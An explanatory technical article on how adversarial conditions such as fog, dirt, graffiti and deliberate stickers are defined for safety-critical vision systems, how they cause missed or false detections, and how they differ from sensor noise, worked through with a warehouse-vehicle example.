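# Adversarial conditions in safety-critical vision systems: how they are defined, how they differ from sensor noise, and which ones endanger people and equipment

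## How a vision system can cause harm

A vision system combines cameras or similar sensors with software that uses their images to identify and locate objects, such as a person four metres ahead or a rack on the left. Engineers call this task perception. A vision system is safety-critical when perception errors can injure people or wreck equipment, usually because a brake or a motor acts on the system's output before a person could check it. These errors often result from a change in the surroundings, such as fog, low sun, a half-hidden sign or dust on the lens. Some engineers call such changes adversarial conditions even when nobody caused them on purpose, while other researchers use "adversarial" only for deliberate attacks.

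Cars with automatic emergency braking, driverless trains, factory robots that share floor space with workers, drones, and spacecraft that land by camera all depend on vision systems. A warehouse is a simpler example because it is indoors, with a level floor and little traffic. Suppose a driverless vehicle carries pallets down an aisle at two metres per second and must stop for a person or a rack in its way. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) uses a similar case, in which a vehicle patrols rooms joined by automatic doors, among shelving, other vehicles and workers who may appear close by.

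Real vehicles of this kind mostly rely on something other than a camera to protect people. *Safe object detection in AMRs*, a survey of autonomous mobile robots, describes safety laser scanners, which are rated for their probability of a dangerous failure. A scanner detects an obstacle but does not identify it. Designers who want the machine to tell a worker from another vehicle are drawn to cameras. In the example, a camera is used in place of the scanner.

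### From the scene to the brake

Light from the roof lamps reflects off the clothes of a worker in the aisle, and a little of it reaches the vehicle's lens. The lens focuses it onto the sensor, a chip covered with light-sensitive cells. Each cell collects light during an exposure, and the electronics convert the amounts into a grid of numbers. Dust on the lens scatters some of the light before it reaches the sensor, and a bright doorway behind the worker can reduce her to a dark shape with hardly any detail. The sensor also adds a small random error, called sensor noise, even when nothing in the scene changes. Later processing cannot recover detail that is missing from the grid.

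The detection algorithm, usually a neural network trained on labelled images, converts the grid into a list of rectangles. Each rectangle has a label such as "person" and a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (Kees, Hoemann and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as an indication of how certain each detection is and notes that most systems filter the list with a fixed confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the software keeps a detection of one worker that scores 0.62 and discards a detection of another that scores 0.46, so the brake controller receives no information about the second worker.

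The software must also work out where the person stands. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (2026) describes a warehouse robot that does this with a single colour camera. One network finds the person, and another estimates the body's position in three dimensions. Designers often want more than one image before the machine reacts. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) sets out a rule under which the software confirms a sign only after detecting it in a minimum number of images from a run. This guards against an error in a single image but delays the reaction, and in half a second the warehouse vehicle moves a metre closer to the worker.

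The decision to brake comes last. In *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026) fitted a golf cart with a radar, a camera and an actuator that pulls the brake pedal. Their software divides the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed, subtracts one second, and brakes when the result drops below 2.5 seconds. Under that rule, the warehouse vehicle would start braking seven metres from a standing worker.

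Other machines slow or stop depending on which zone around them is occupied. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a neural network estimates how much of each zone around a factory robot is occupied. If more than 0.1 percent of the inner zone is occupied, the robot stops. If only the outer zone is occupied, it slows to 70 percent of normal speed. Workers repeatedly triggered the system when they came to load and unload parts. Its developers present it as a research prototype without safety certification.

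### Missed objects and false detections

A detector can miss an object that is there (a false negative) or report one that is not (a false positive, or false detection).

If the detector misses the worker, the vehicle keeps its speed and hits her. If it misses a rack, the vehicle hits an upright, which bends steel and breaks goods but injures someone only if a pallet falls on them. False detections cause harm less directly. When the software mistakes a reflection on a wet floor for a person, the vehicle brakes hard in an empty aisle, where its load may slide off or the vehicle behind may run into it. On the road, ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) describes an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway.

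Kees and colleagues, who work on cars, treat missing a pedestrian as a worse error than braking needlessly. A miss means a frontal collision with an unprotected person, while needless braking risks a rear-end collision in which the bodywork protects the occupants. They add that a second sensor can check a reported pedestrian but has nothing to check when a pedestrian goes unreported. They call this ranking a simplification, and it depends on who else is in control. A driver who must still watch the road can brake for a pedestrian the software missed, but the warehouse vehicle has no driver to do this.

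Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but causes the system to miss more obstacles. On the golf cart, the radar finds a target and the camera only confirms it, by measuring the share of edge pixels in that patch of the image. This share is a cruder measure than a neural network's confidence, but the threshold has the same function. Akula and colleagues tested several thresholds on 317 patches that one of them had labelled by hand, 159 with an obstacle and 158 without. At 2.5 percent, the system missed one obstacle and raised 80 false alarms. At 8 percent, it missed 29 obstacles and raised 24 false alarms. They chose the lower threshold for the vehicle, which braked in all 33 staged runs with a real threat and also in all three runs where the objects stood outside its path.

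In ordinary daytime driving, 78 percent of the patches that the camera confirmed actually contained an obstacle. In the evening, with the threshold unchanged, the share fell to 27 percent because street lamps and shiny surfaces produced extra edges. The sample is small and comes from a single vehicle.

One way to choose a threshold is to test the detector on a set of images. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) proposes the value at which the detector misses the fewest pedestrians in the foreground. Even if it misses none in those images, it may miss some in others. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews work in which researchers tuned thresholds on familiar data and then tested the detector on a different collection of street scenes, where most of its errors were missed objects. Correcting the confidence scores did not solve the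 problem either, because fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

Kees and colleagues therefore suggest varying the threshold. Their software measures properties such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, estimates how much an image differs from the training images, and lowers the threshold as the difference grows. The vehicle would then stop more readily when its images are poor, but it would also make more needless stops.

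### Hazard, harm, risk and the operational design domain

Whether a missed detection matters depends on what the machine can do to its surroundings, and safety engineers have standard terms for describing this. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Some standards cover property damage more narrowly. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In the warehouse, a loaded vehicle that fails to brake for an obstacle is a hazard even while the aisle is empty. When a worker steps into the aisle, she is exposed to the hazard, which the guide calls a hazardous situation.

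Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how often the dangerous event happens, and whether those people can get out of the way. A missed detection therefore carries more risk at shift change than at three in the morning, and less if workers can hear the vehicle coming. The vehicle's speed and the weight of its load affect the severity. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe vehicle still carries some risk.

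All these estimates assume that the system is within its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. For the warehouse vehicle, these might be an indoor hall, a level, dry floor, lighting above a stated brightness, and a top speed of two metres per second. The domain also covers people. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) specifies a human walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, which leaves out anyone who runs. Standards have similar limits. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the safety standard for driverless warehouse vehicles, does not cover the additional hazards of extreme climates or freezer work, and the 2026 draft revision keeps that exclusion.

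### Harm with no broken part

A vision system can injure someone even when it has none of the faults that traditional safety engineering looks for, such as a cracked lens, a loose cable or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers this case for road vehicles, where a system behaves dangerously because it was not able, or not specified, to handle a situation. ISO calls the circumstance that sets off the behaviour a triggering condition.

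Kurzidem and colleagues used a person detector to trigger a robot arm's safety stop in a mock-up of a production hall, with three cameras hung from the ceiling around the arm. Driverless vehicles also crossed the area, and the arm was meant to keep working when one came near, because the team did not count a collision between the two machines as a safety hazard. The test set had 2,520 images, including deliberately hard cases. The detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 people labelled in the set, about one in four.

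Their target was fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. The detector fell far short of this on single images, so they calculated the effect of pooling several images in a row. With a miss rate of 0.2518 per image, the chance of nine consecutive misses is 0.2518⁹, or about four in a million. This is below 10⁻⁵, but it is a chance per nine images, while the target is per hour. At ten images a second, an hour contains 4,000 groups of nine. With a person always in view, the system would miss about 0.016 groups an hour, more than a thousand times the target. If the system required three detections in nine images before it reacted, the chance of failing to confirm a person would rise to about one in 700 per group.

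Kurzidem and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplication works only if the misses are independent. Most training images show people standing or walking, so a detector may miss a worker who crouches to tie a shoe. Because she looks much the same in all nine images, a detector that misses her in the first may well miss her in the rest. The same applies to someone behind a large box or in a fire-protection suit. The team added a conventional motion detector as a backup, which helps as long as the worker moves.

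In that scene the camera, the computer and the brakes all work as built. The stated conditions allow staff to move freely, so they include the crouching worker, but the detector is not good enough at finding her. ISO calls this a performance insufficiency. If the designers' description of the task has a gap, ISO calls that an insufficiency of specification.

Indoor fog shows how such a gap can arise. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) count fog and heavy rain among the dangers for a driverless train, but say such weather is generally no concern for vehicles inside a factory. Fog can also form indoors, however. In *CorrGAN*, Haque, Budnik and Yang (2022) list it among the natural disturbances on a factory floor, where it comes from steam cleaning and disinfectant spray, and warn that the resulting errors could damage equipment or injure people. A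 designer who assumes that fog occurs only outdoors could leave it out of the specification, and a warehouse vehicle could then first encounter steam when a worker is behind it.

NASA probably lost its Ingenuity helicopter on Mars because its vision system failed. The helicopter measured its speed by tracking surface features with a downward-looking camera, a method its designers built for flat, pebbly ground. By its 72nd flight, in January 2024, it had reached steep and nearly featureless sand ripples. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the most likely explanation is that the camera found too few features to track, the helicopter landed with too much sideways speed, and the impact led its rotor blades to snap. SpaceNews reported that the navigation system had already begun having trouble on flight 70 and forced an emergency landing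 on flight 71.

### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers have several ways to find dangerous conditions before or after somebody gets hurt. Conceptual work defines what counts as a dangerous condition. Expert analysis can identify conditions that no machine has yet met, but it offers little information on how often they will occur. Risk assessment adds estimates of probability and severity, often based on judgement. A simulator can replay a rare scene thousands of times, but the results are useful only if its images resemble what a camera records. When Kees and colleagues compared images from CARLA, a popular driving simulator, with real street photographs, the quality measurements of the two sets barely overlapped. Physical tests avoid that problem but cover far fewer situations. Accident investigations start from harm that has already happened, often with limited records. Håvard Grip,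 the first pilot of the Mars helicopter Ingenuity, said that in an investigation conducted from Earth, "you don't have any black boxes or eyewitnesses".

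## What counts as an adversarial condition

Under the broad definition, an adversarial condition is an event that perturbs the environment in which a vision system normally works, whether or not anyone intended it. Steam from a cleaning machine and a sticker designed to fool the camera both qualify. The definition doesn't specify what "normally" means, whether an "event" can last for years, or whether a condition that could never hurt anyone should count.

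### What "normal" refers to

A perturbation is better defined as a departure from the conditions for which the designers built or tested the system, however common that departure is. For example, low morning sun may cause glare through the warehouse's east-facing loading door every day, and that glare can still hide a worker.

Conditions inside a system's operational design domain (ODD) can still be adversarial. Schnitzer and colleagues, in their safety argument for a driverless train, require the track detector to withstand "adversarial conditions specified in the ODD". Their list includes poor lighting, bad weather, dust and droplets on the lens, and partly hidden objects, all of which the designers foresaw and undertook to handle. They admit that it is hard to show that such a list is complete, and they ask for a separate analysis to find conditions missing from it.

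The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) makes a similar distinction. Its performance requirements for fully automated vehicles have separate headings for nominal traffic, critical traffic, the boundaries of the operational design domain, and failures. A vehicle in an emergency can therefore be outside nominal traffic but still within its operational design domain. The Commission has since changed several of the regulation's definitions.

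Engineers can also grade each influence on a scale, as *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) does for a camera. A scratch on the lens is "normal" if it is visually insignificant, "low" if the software tolerates it, and "high" if it impairs object detection. Sensor engineers and safety assessors would check which influences matter. If they don't know an influence's effect in advance, the method calls for tests or simulation, so determining what is normal for a given camera is partly experimental.

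### Events and lasting states

A fog bank that clears after an hour is plainly an event, but a bush that took three summers to grow over a road sign is harder to call one. If only changes counted, a car that first drove past after the bush had grown would face no adversarial condition, even though the bush blocked its camera's view of the sign.

Definitions from neighbouring fields avoid this problem by referring to conditions. *Adversity (glossary)* (2025), from the online systems engineering guide SEBoK, defines adversity as a condition that may degrade a system's desired capability. The US Department of Energy's *Adverse Environment*, written for the safety of nuclear explosives, covers deliberate acts, human error and equipment malfunctions, and adds "the conditions those events create". In the warehouse, that would include both a forklift splitting a sack of flour and the dust that hangs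 in the aisle afterwards.

Recording how long a condition lasts is still useful, because combining several images helps against a flash of glare but not against dust that stays on the lens.

### Whether harm belongs in the definition

Some definitions require at least the possibility of damage. One definition in the *adversity* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers conditions that can cause a loss of assets, including attacks, hazards and disruptions. Another definition there lists adverse conditions, stresses, attacks and compromises without mentioning loss. The handbook entry *Adversarial Attack* covers any perturbation of a system's input that makes the system fail or puts it in a dangerous state. It treats a malicious attacker as typical but does not require one.

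A definition of adversarial conditions that includes harm produces a short list on which every item matters. But an engineer cannot apply it without knowing a lot about the machine and its surroundings. Steam in an aisle closed to staff cannot injure anyone, but the same steam can once the aisle opens. The engineer would therefore have to finish the risk assessment before knowing which conditions to assess.

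The broad definition does not require harm, so the engineer can list the steam before working out its consequences. The resulting list is long and includes trivial entries, such as a new poster on the warehouse wall. A second step has to remove them, for example by keeping only those that could act as triggering conditions under ISO 21448.

### Everything that contributes to a crash

*Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles* (Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel, 2024) defines "adversarial" very broadly, as any element that may contribute to a crash or another failure of an automated car, including the car itself. Worn tyres, a software bug and an inattentive driver all qualify.

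The team began with the 588 crash records that a public database of automated-vehicle accidents held in December 2022. Most came from California, which requires companies testing automated vehicles to report any collision that causes damage, injury or death. The records clustered around a few causes, so the team added cases from news headlines, well-known accidents and personal experience. They also added problems that might cause harm only later, such as poor maintenance. They then grouped similar elements until none was left over, producing 15 classes in three categories.

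To test the scheme, they took 117 more California crash reports, from January to September 2023, and discarded one because its details were inconsistent. For each of the other 116 crashes, they picked the most significant element and looked for a class that fitted it.

| Category | Crashes by main element | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle and its driver | driver 14, software 6, mechanics 0, consumables and maintenance 0 | 20 |
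| Natural environment | pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users 10, animals 1, ambient lighting 0, weather 0 | 11 |
| Built environment | other vehicles 72, protrusions such as debris 4, intrusions such as potholes 2, flying objects 2, suspended objects 2, traffic infrastructure 1, surface condition 0 | 83 |
| No class fitted | opened doors of parked vehicles 2 | 2 |

The scheme covered 114 of the 116 crashes (98.3 percent). In the other two, someone opened the door of a parked vehicle into the automated car's path. Saffary and colleagues could not decide whether to classify the door with the person, the vehicle or the suspended objects, so they proposed widening the class for other vehicles to include parked ones and their doors.

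The high score is weaker evidence than it looks, because broad classes will fit nearly any crash and the lead author alone judged how hard each case was to place (95 easy, 18 moderate, one difficult and two undecided). The test did not measure whether a second person would sort the crashes the same way, which matters because some of the boundaries are unusual. Pedestrians belong to the natural environment because they are unpredictable, while the drivers of other vehicles belong to the built environment. No class covers plants, so a bush in front of a sign would probably have to go under traffic infrastructure.

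Other vehicles were the main element in 62 percent of the crashes, but the reports cover collisions regardless of fault, including ones in which the automated car may have detected everything correctly. The zeros for weather, lighting and road surface don't show that rain and darkness are harmless, because the table counts only the main element in each crash. Of the 116 crashes, 101 had several possible elements, so darkness may have played a part in a crash filed under pedestrians. The reports also don't record how many miles the cars drove in rain or at night without crashing.

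Having every contributing cause in one scheme helps developers who want to know why a car crashed or to build varied test scenes, but "adversarial" then means little more than "relevant to a crash". A car in the next lane is part of the normal environment, and on the broad definition it becomes a perturbation only when it does something the system was not designed for. Low brake fluid is not part of the environment, and ordinary maintenance and fault analysis already deal with it. Saffary and colleagues also leave intent out of their classes, so they group weathered signs with vandalised ones, although they suggest that a later version could record how much control an attacker has.

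### Any measurable departure from nominal

*Don't Fool Me Twice* (Ravie, Jong and colleagues, 2026) defines an adversity as any disturbance that makes a robot's operating signals deviate measurably from nominal behaviour. A second wording is stricter, because it also requires the disturbance to degrade the robot's ability to do its task. A draught might push a drone a few centimetres off its line without affecting its task, which would meet only the first definition.

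The rule that their software applies is short:

a(t) = 1 if ν(t) > θ, and a(t) = 0 otherwise.

Here ν(t) is the signal at time t, θ is a threshold, and a value of 1 means the robot is experiencing an adversity. For a drone, the signal is the distance between its planned and actual positions. For a wheeled robot that locates itself by camera, it is the uncertainty of the position estimate, which the software computes by adding the variances of the estimated quantities. The team sets θ after a calibration run in undisturbed space, which shows how much the signal varies when nothing is wrong.

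The paper gives no value for θ, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's position error stays below 0.12 metres during calibration, and its engineers set θ at 0.15 metres. At one moment the plan puts the vehicle 12.00 metres along the aisle and 3.00 metres from the wall, but it is at 12.06 and 3.08. The error is √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10 metres, so a(t) = 0. A few seconds later it should be at 14.00 and 3.00 but is at 13.88 and 3.16. The error is now √(0.12² + 0.16²) = 0.20 metres, so a(t) = 1.

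The result is the same whether oil on the floor or a bad camera image pushed the vehicle off its path, which Ravie and colleagues regard as a strength. Their software treats a wheeled robot losing its position in front of a blank surface and a drone drifting in the wind as identical events. The definition also adapts to the machine, so a wet floor is an adversity for a wheeled robot but not for a drone.

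Once a(t) reaches 1, the software sends an image and a description of the drift to a vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, to identify a possible cause. It stores the answer so the robot can plan around similar objects later. The team compared this with querying a model every four seconds for anything that looked dangerous. In a 40-second episode with one real cause, the regular queries produced 30 to 40 suspected hazards, so fewer than 5 percent were correct. When the software sent queries only after a drift, 85.7 percent of the best model's answers were correct.

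In a simulated warehouse with fans, vents and open windows, a drone with the full system survived 81.8 percent of its runs. With a planner that avoided only solid obstacles it survived 40.9 percent, and with one that looked for hazards in advance it survived 59.1 percent. The paper reports 25 runs, but these percentages correspond to 18, 9 and 13 out of 22, so the full system's lead over the planner that looked ahead is about five runs.

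The team also tested a real wheeled robot that tracks its motion by matching visual features from one image to the next. They placed plain bedsheets near the turns of a narrow corridor, which left the camera with few features to match. With the new system added to a standard planner, the share of geometrically consistent matches rose from 0.28 to 0.45, and the time with a poor position estimate fell from 8.3 to 3.7 seconds. These are averages over 40 successful runs, and the spread in the times was about as large as the averages or larger. The team then shone pocket torches at the depth camera but gave no comparable figures.

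These experiments support the definition for disturbances that push a robot off course or make it unsure of its position. Many perception errors do neither. If the detector misses a crouching worker, the warehouse vehicle stays on its planned path and keeps a precise estimate of its position. Both signals remain low, and a(t) is still 0 as the vehicle reaches her. Engineers could monitor another signal, such as disagreement between the camera and a laser scanner, but they would first have to foresee that kind of error. Even a suitable signal identifies a condition only after it has affected the robot. This delay is acceptable for a drone that can learn from a gust, but much less acceptable when the first encounter could injure someone.

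### Only what someone does on purpose

In computer security and much of machine learning, "adversarial" implies an adversary. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla et al., 2020) defines adversarial perturbations as "purposefully crafted alterations" of the environment or of sensor measurements, made to defeat the system. One of its examples is a sticker placed on an object.

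"Adversarial" still commonly refers to deliberate manipulation. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) reviews 237 papers and uses "adversarial threats" for manipulation such as stickers on traffic signs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from NIST, excludes failures that happen without an attack, such as plain inaccuracy. But *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), by another NIST team with the same lead author, uses the word more broadly and counts weather among its "adversarial driving scenarios".

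Modas and colleagues also give a formal condition. Let x be the original signal, g(x) the altered signal, and f the system's decision. The alteration is adversarial if

f(g(x)) ≠ f(x), while D(g(x), x) < ε.

The first part means that the decision changes. In the second, D measures how much the altered signal differs from the original, and ε limits this difference to a small amount so that most of the information survives. The altered signal must also be one that the sensor could legitimately receive.

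The formula does not include purpose, so a few raindrops that happen to turn "person" into "no person" can satisfy it just as a crafted sticker can. Only the verbal definition separates the accident from the attack. The limit ε also excludes many of the worst natural disturbances, such as dense fog or a bush that covers a whole sign, because they remove too much information to fall within any small limit. The formula also compares the new decision with the old one rather than with the correct one. If the software had missed a worker and a change of light made it detect her, that change would count too.

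Testing gives a practical reason to keep intent in the definition. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the safety of world models, software that predicts what will happen if a machine takes a given action. It classes rare or unfamiliar situations as non-adversarial when the environment produces them without deliberate manipulation. A natural failure and an attack can affect the same part of a system, but according to the survey, they need different evidence.

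For an attack, Wang and colleagues want evaluators to state the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows and can alter, and whether the attacker can adjust after a failed attempt. For environmental failures, they ask for the range of conditions in training and testing, the assumed disturbances and the severity of the consequences. They conclude that resistance to random corruption is not evidence that a system can resist an adaptive attacker. In their scheme, even testing against a deliberate attack provides little evidence about adaptive attackers if the attack stays the same throughout the test.

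A detector that passes tests with randomly placed dirt may still be vulnerable to an attacker. Suppose a patch of dirt makes a detector miss a sign in only one of 10,000 possible positions. A test with 1,000 random positions has about a 90 percent chance of finding no failure. That result is reasonable for dirt, which will rarely land in the one harmful position, but an attacker who can keep trying positions needs to find only that one. Withstanding small crafted changes doesn't show that a detector is safe in natural conditions either, since it may still fail in fog, which alters the whole image.

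### Fog, a bush, graffiti and a sticker

These usages draw on two criteria. Under an intent criterion, a condition is adversarial only if somebody created it to cause an error. Under an effect criterion, it is adversarial only if it changes the system's output or behaviour. The criteria give different results for four things that can stop a car from reading a road sign.

| Condition | Intent criterion | Effect criterion |
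|---|---|---|
| Fog | No | Yes, if it is dense enough to make this system miss or misread the sign |
| A bush in front of the sign | No | Yes, if it hides enough of the sign |
| Graffiti on the sign | Usually no | Yes, if the software misses or misreads the sign |
| A sticker made to deceive | Yes, even if it fails | Only if it works |

Graffiti is hard to classify by intent. The person who sprayed it acted deliberately but probably wanted to leave a mark, and may never have thought about a car's camera. If an attack only has to be deliberate, graffiti counts as one. If the purpose must be to cause a machine error, graffiti usually doesn't count, but the same paint would if the person who sprayed it had the camera in mind.

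The intent criterion helps determine how to respond. A road authority can trim the bush and clean the sign, and testing with many bushes and kinds of graffiti gives a fair idea of how the car will cope. Removing the sticker is not enough, because whoever made it can return with a better one. But a safety analysis that covered only deliberate interference would leave out the fog, the bush and most graffiti, any of which could send a car through a junction without stopping. Intent may also be impossible to determine from a camera image. *AdvRain* (Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) showed that an attacker can imitate raindrops on a lens, so an image with drops in it does not reveal whether anyone put them there on purpose.

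Engineers can apply an effect criterion without knowing anyone's motives, by running the software on images with and without the condition. The result applies only to the system and software version they tested. Graffiti that fools one car may not affect another, and a software update can change which conditions count as adversarial. A deceptive sticker that currently fails to fool the software would not count, although a security team would want to know that somebody had tried. Nobody can apply the criterion to a condition they have not yet tested or encountered.

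The broad definition covers all four as soon as they depart from the conditions the car was designed or tested for, even if no one has measured an effect or looked for an attacker. That suits the early stage of a hazard analysis, when leaving something out is worse than listing too much. The narrower term "adversarial attack" can then distinguish the sticker from the other three. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* similarly lists malicious attacks in the same table as low light and obstructions. One table is enough for identifying hazards, but attacks also need a test in which the attacker can adapt.

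## How adversarial conditions differ from sensor noise

Sensor noise is always present, so manufacturers can measure it in a laboratory and list it on a datasheet. Adversarial conditions such as fog, steam and defaced signs come and go, and a datasheet can't show their effects. Confusing the two leads to the wrong remedy, such as installing a better sensor chip when the problem is steam in an aisle.

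A simple equation separates them:

y = R(s) + n

Here s is the light that reaches the camera from the scene, R(s) is the reading the sensor would give without randomness, and n is the sensor noise, the random error in one image. Fog changes s, so it would change the reading of a perfect camera too.

### Noise in an unchanging scene

EMVA 1288 is the European Machine Vision Association's standard for measuring cameras. Its current model for cameras with a linear response, set out in Release 4.0 (EMVA, 2021), describes how a single pixel responds to light. Photons strike the pixel during the exposure and release electrons. The electronics convert the charge into a voltage, amplify it, and turn it into a whole number.

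Photons arrive at random, so the number of electrons a pixel collects varies between equal exposures. This variation is called shot noise. The count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons on average therefore has shot noise of √10,000 = 100 electrons, or 1 percent of the signal, while one that collects 100 electrons has shot noise of 10 electrons, or 10 percent. Shot noise comes from the light itself, so it is the same for every type of camera.

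Read noise comes from the circuits that read out and amplify the charge, and it doesn't depend on the amount of light. Dark current consists of electrons that heat releases inside the sensor, even with the lens covered. Their number grows with the exposure time and usually with temperature. On average they add a constant offset to the reading, but their number also fluctuates, which adds more noise. Leaving out a small rounding error from the last step, the total is

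σ² = μ + r² + D·t

where σ is the total noise in electrons, μ is the mean number of electrons released by light, r is the read noise, D is the dark current in electrons per second, and t is the exposure time.

Some pixels also have a slightly higher offset than others, and some respond more strongly to the same light. Engineers often call these differences fixed-pattern noise, but EMVA considers that name misleading because the pattern does not vary in time, and prefers "nonuniformity". In the equation above, nonuniformity belongs in R(s) because each pixel has its own response.

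Averaging images separates random noise from the fixed pattern. Under the standard's assumption that the random error in one pixel is independent of the errors in all other pixels and in the next image, averaging N images divides the random noise by √N. Averaging 16 images therefore reduces the shot noise in the example from 100 electrons to 25. The fixed pattern is unchanged, so a laboratory measures it by averaging many images until little random noise is left. To measure the random noise, the laboratory subtracts one image from another taken at the same exposure, which cancels the pattern.

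### What fog does to contrast

Fog acts on the light before it reaches the sensor. It weakens the light coming from an object and scatters other light into the camera, which produces a bright veil. Treibitz and Schechner (2012), in *Resolution loss without imaging blur*, describe both effects in one equation:

I = L·T + a + n

I is the recorded image, L is the light that the object would send to the camera in clear air, T is the fraction of that light that reaches the camera, a is the added veiling light, and n is random noise. In haze, T = e^(−βz) and a = A(1 − T), where z is the distance to the object, β measures how strongly each metre of air weakens the light, and A is the brightness of the veiling light at a very large distance.

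Meteorologists express the density of fog as a distance. The World Meteorological Organization's *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of its guide to instruments, defines the meteorological optical range as the length of air that reduces a beam of light to 5 percent of its original strength. If V is that distance, the extinction coefficient is β = ln(1/0.05)/V, or about 3/V. By Koschmieder's law, a black object seen against the horizon loses contrast at the same rate, so its contrast also falls to 5 percent at distance V.

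Suppose steam reduces visibility in the warehouse to 50 metres and a worker stands 25 metres from the camera. The fraction of light that gets through is

T = 0.05^(25/50) = √0.05 ≈ 0.22

In clear air, a pixel showing her jacket collects 10,000 electrons and a pixel showing the wall just behind her collects 7,000, a difference of 3,000. If the veil's full brightness is 10,000 electrons, the jacket pixel still collects 10,000, because the veil adds exactly as much light as the jacket has lost. The wall pixel rises to about 9,330, which reduces the difference to about 670.

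Averaging 16 images cuts the shot noise on the jacket from 100 electrons to 25, but the difference stays at 670 because every image contains the same loss. Software can restore the difference to 3,000 by subtracting the veil and multiplying the rest by 4.5. This also multiplies the noise by 4.5, so the jacket stands out from the noise no better than before.

Averaging can still make the worker easier to find because it reduces the noise, although the contrast remains poor. The noise in the difference between the two pixels is √(10,000 + 9,330), or about 139 electrons. In a single foggy image, the difference is 4.8 times that noise, compared with 23 times in clear air. Averaging 16 foggy images raises the ratio to 19.

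Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured this benefit outdoors in *Harnessing Optical Imaging Limit through Atmospheric Scattering Media*. They photographed a test chart five kilometres away, once every tenth of a second, and averaged 200 images. Averaging increased the distance at which they could make out the chart's pattern by a factor of 1.2. The noise stopped falling after about 100 images, so part of it did not behave like the independent random error in the camera standard. Collecting 200 images takes 20 seconds, during which the warehouse vehicle would travel 40 metres.

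They also tested two cameras in a fog chamber, 16 metres from the chart. Noise limited the camera with 16-bit output, while the camera with 8-bit output was limited mainly by the smallest difference in brightness it could record. Software that enhanced contrast let the 8-bit camera cope with about 12 percent more fog, measured as optical thickness (β times distance), but helped less with small details.

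Large objects stay visible through fog better than small ones. Treibitz and Schechner illustrate this with photographs of a city in mist. At two kilometres, contrast stretching still revealed the outline of a building but not its windows, and at 3.5 kilometres the outline was gone too. The eye or software can average out the noise over the many pixels that a large object covers, but a window covers only a few. Fog also increases the noise slightly, because the veil adds photons with their own shot noise. In the warehouse, the noise on the wall pixel rises from 84 electrons to 97.

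The 22 percent figure is approximate. Koschmieder's law assumes a view against the horizon sky, even lighting along the line of sight, and fog that scatters light the same way in every horizontal direction. A warehouse aisle under roof lamps meets none of these conditions exactly. Lee and Shang (2016), in *Visibility*, argue that the model works only where an object of ordinary size is visible from tens of kilometres away. The Met Office's *How we measure visibility* describes the optical range as usually close to, but not the same as, visibility judged by contrast.

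The position of the lamps also affects contrast in fog. In *On the effectiveness of the Meteorological Optical Range for representing visibility*, Cassanelli, Cattini and Rovati (2026) pointed a camera at a black disc with a white ring around it, through one metre of artificial fog. They moved a lamp in five-degree steps from straight in front of the disc to 85 degrees to the side, and measured the contrast as the fog thinned. Once the optical range exceeded 40 metres, the contrast was nearly the same at every angle. In denser fog, it recovered soonest with the lamp at 30 to 65 degrees. When the lamp was close to the camera's line of sight, the fog scattered light back and spread a glow over the image, as happens with headlamps on a road. The 40-metre mark applies to that short chamber, and a camera looking through 25 metres of fog would probably be sensitive to the lamp's position in much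 thinner fog.

### Telling noise from a perturbation

These differences suggest several checks that an engineer can carry out on a suspicious image.

| Check | Random noise | Fixed pattern | Fog | Dirt on the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does it arise? | In the photon count and the electronics | In differences between pixels | In the air | On the front of the camera |
| Does it persist over several images? | No, it is different each time | Yes | Yes, though it drifts | Yes, until someone cleans it |
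| Does it affect neighbouring pixels together? | No | Sometimes, as stripes along rows or columns | Yes | Yes |
| Does a second camera nearby record it too? | No | No | Yes | Usually not |
| Does it depend on the scene? | Only on brightness | Only on brightness | On distance and lighting | On lighting, especially a lamp or sun in view |
| Does averaging images reduce it? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does a stored correction remove it? | Only the average offset | Largely | No, because the fog changes | Partly, until the dirt changes |

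An engineer needs more than one check to tell sensor noise from adversarial conditions. Fixed-pattern noise comes from the chip and fog is in the air, but both persist across frames, so persistence alone cannot distinguish them. Covering the lens separates them, because the fog disappears from the image while any pattern in the pixels' offsets remains. Differences in the pixels' sensitivity show up only in light, so the engineer would also photograph an evenly lit white surface.

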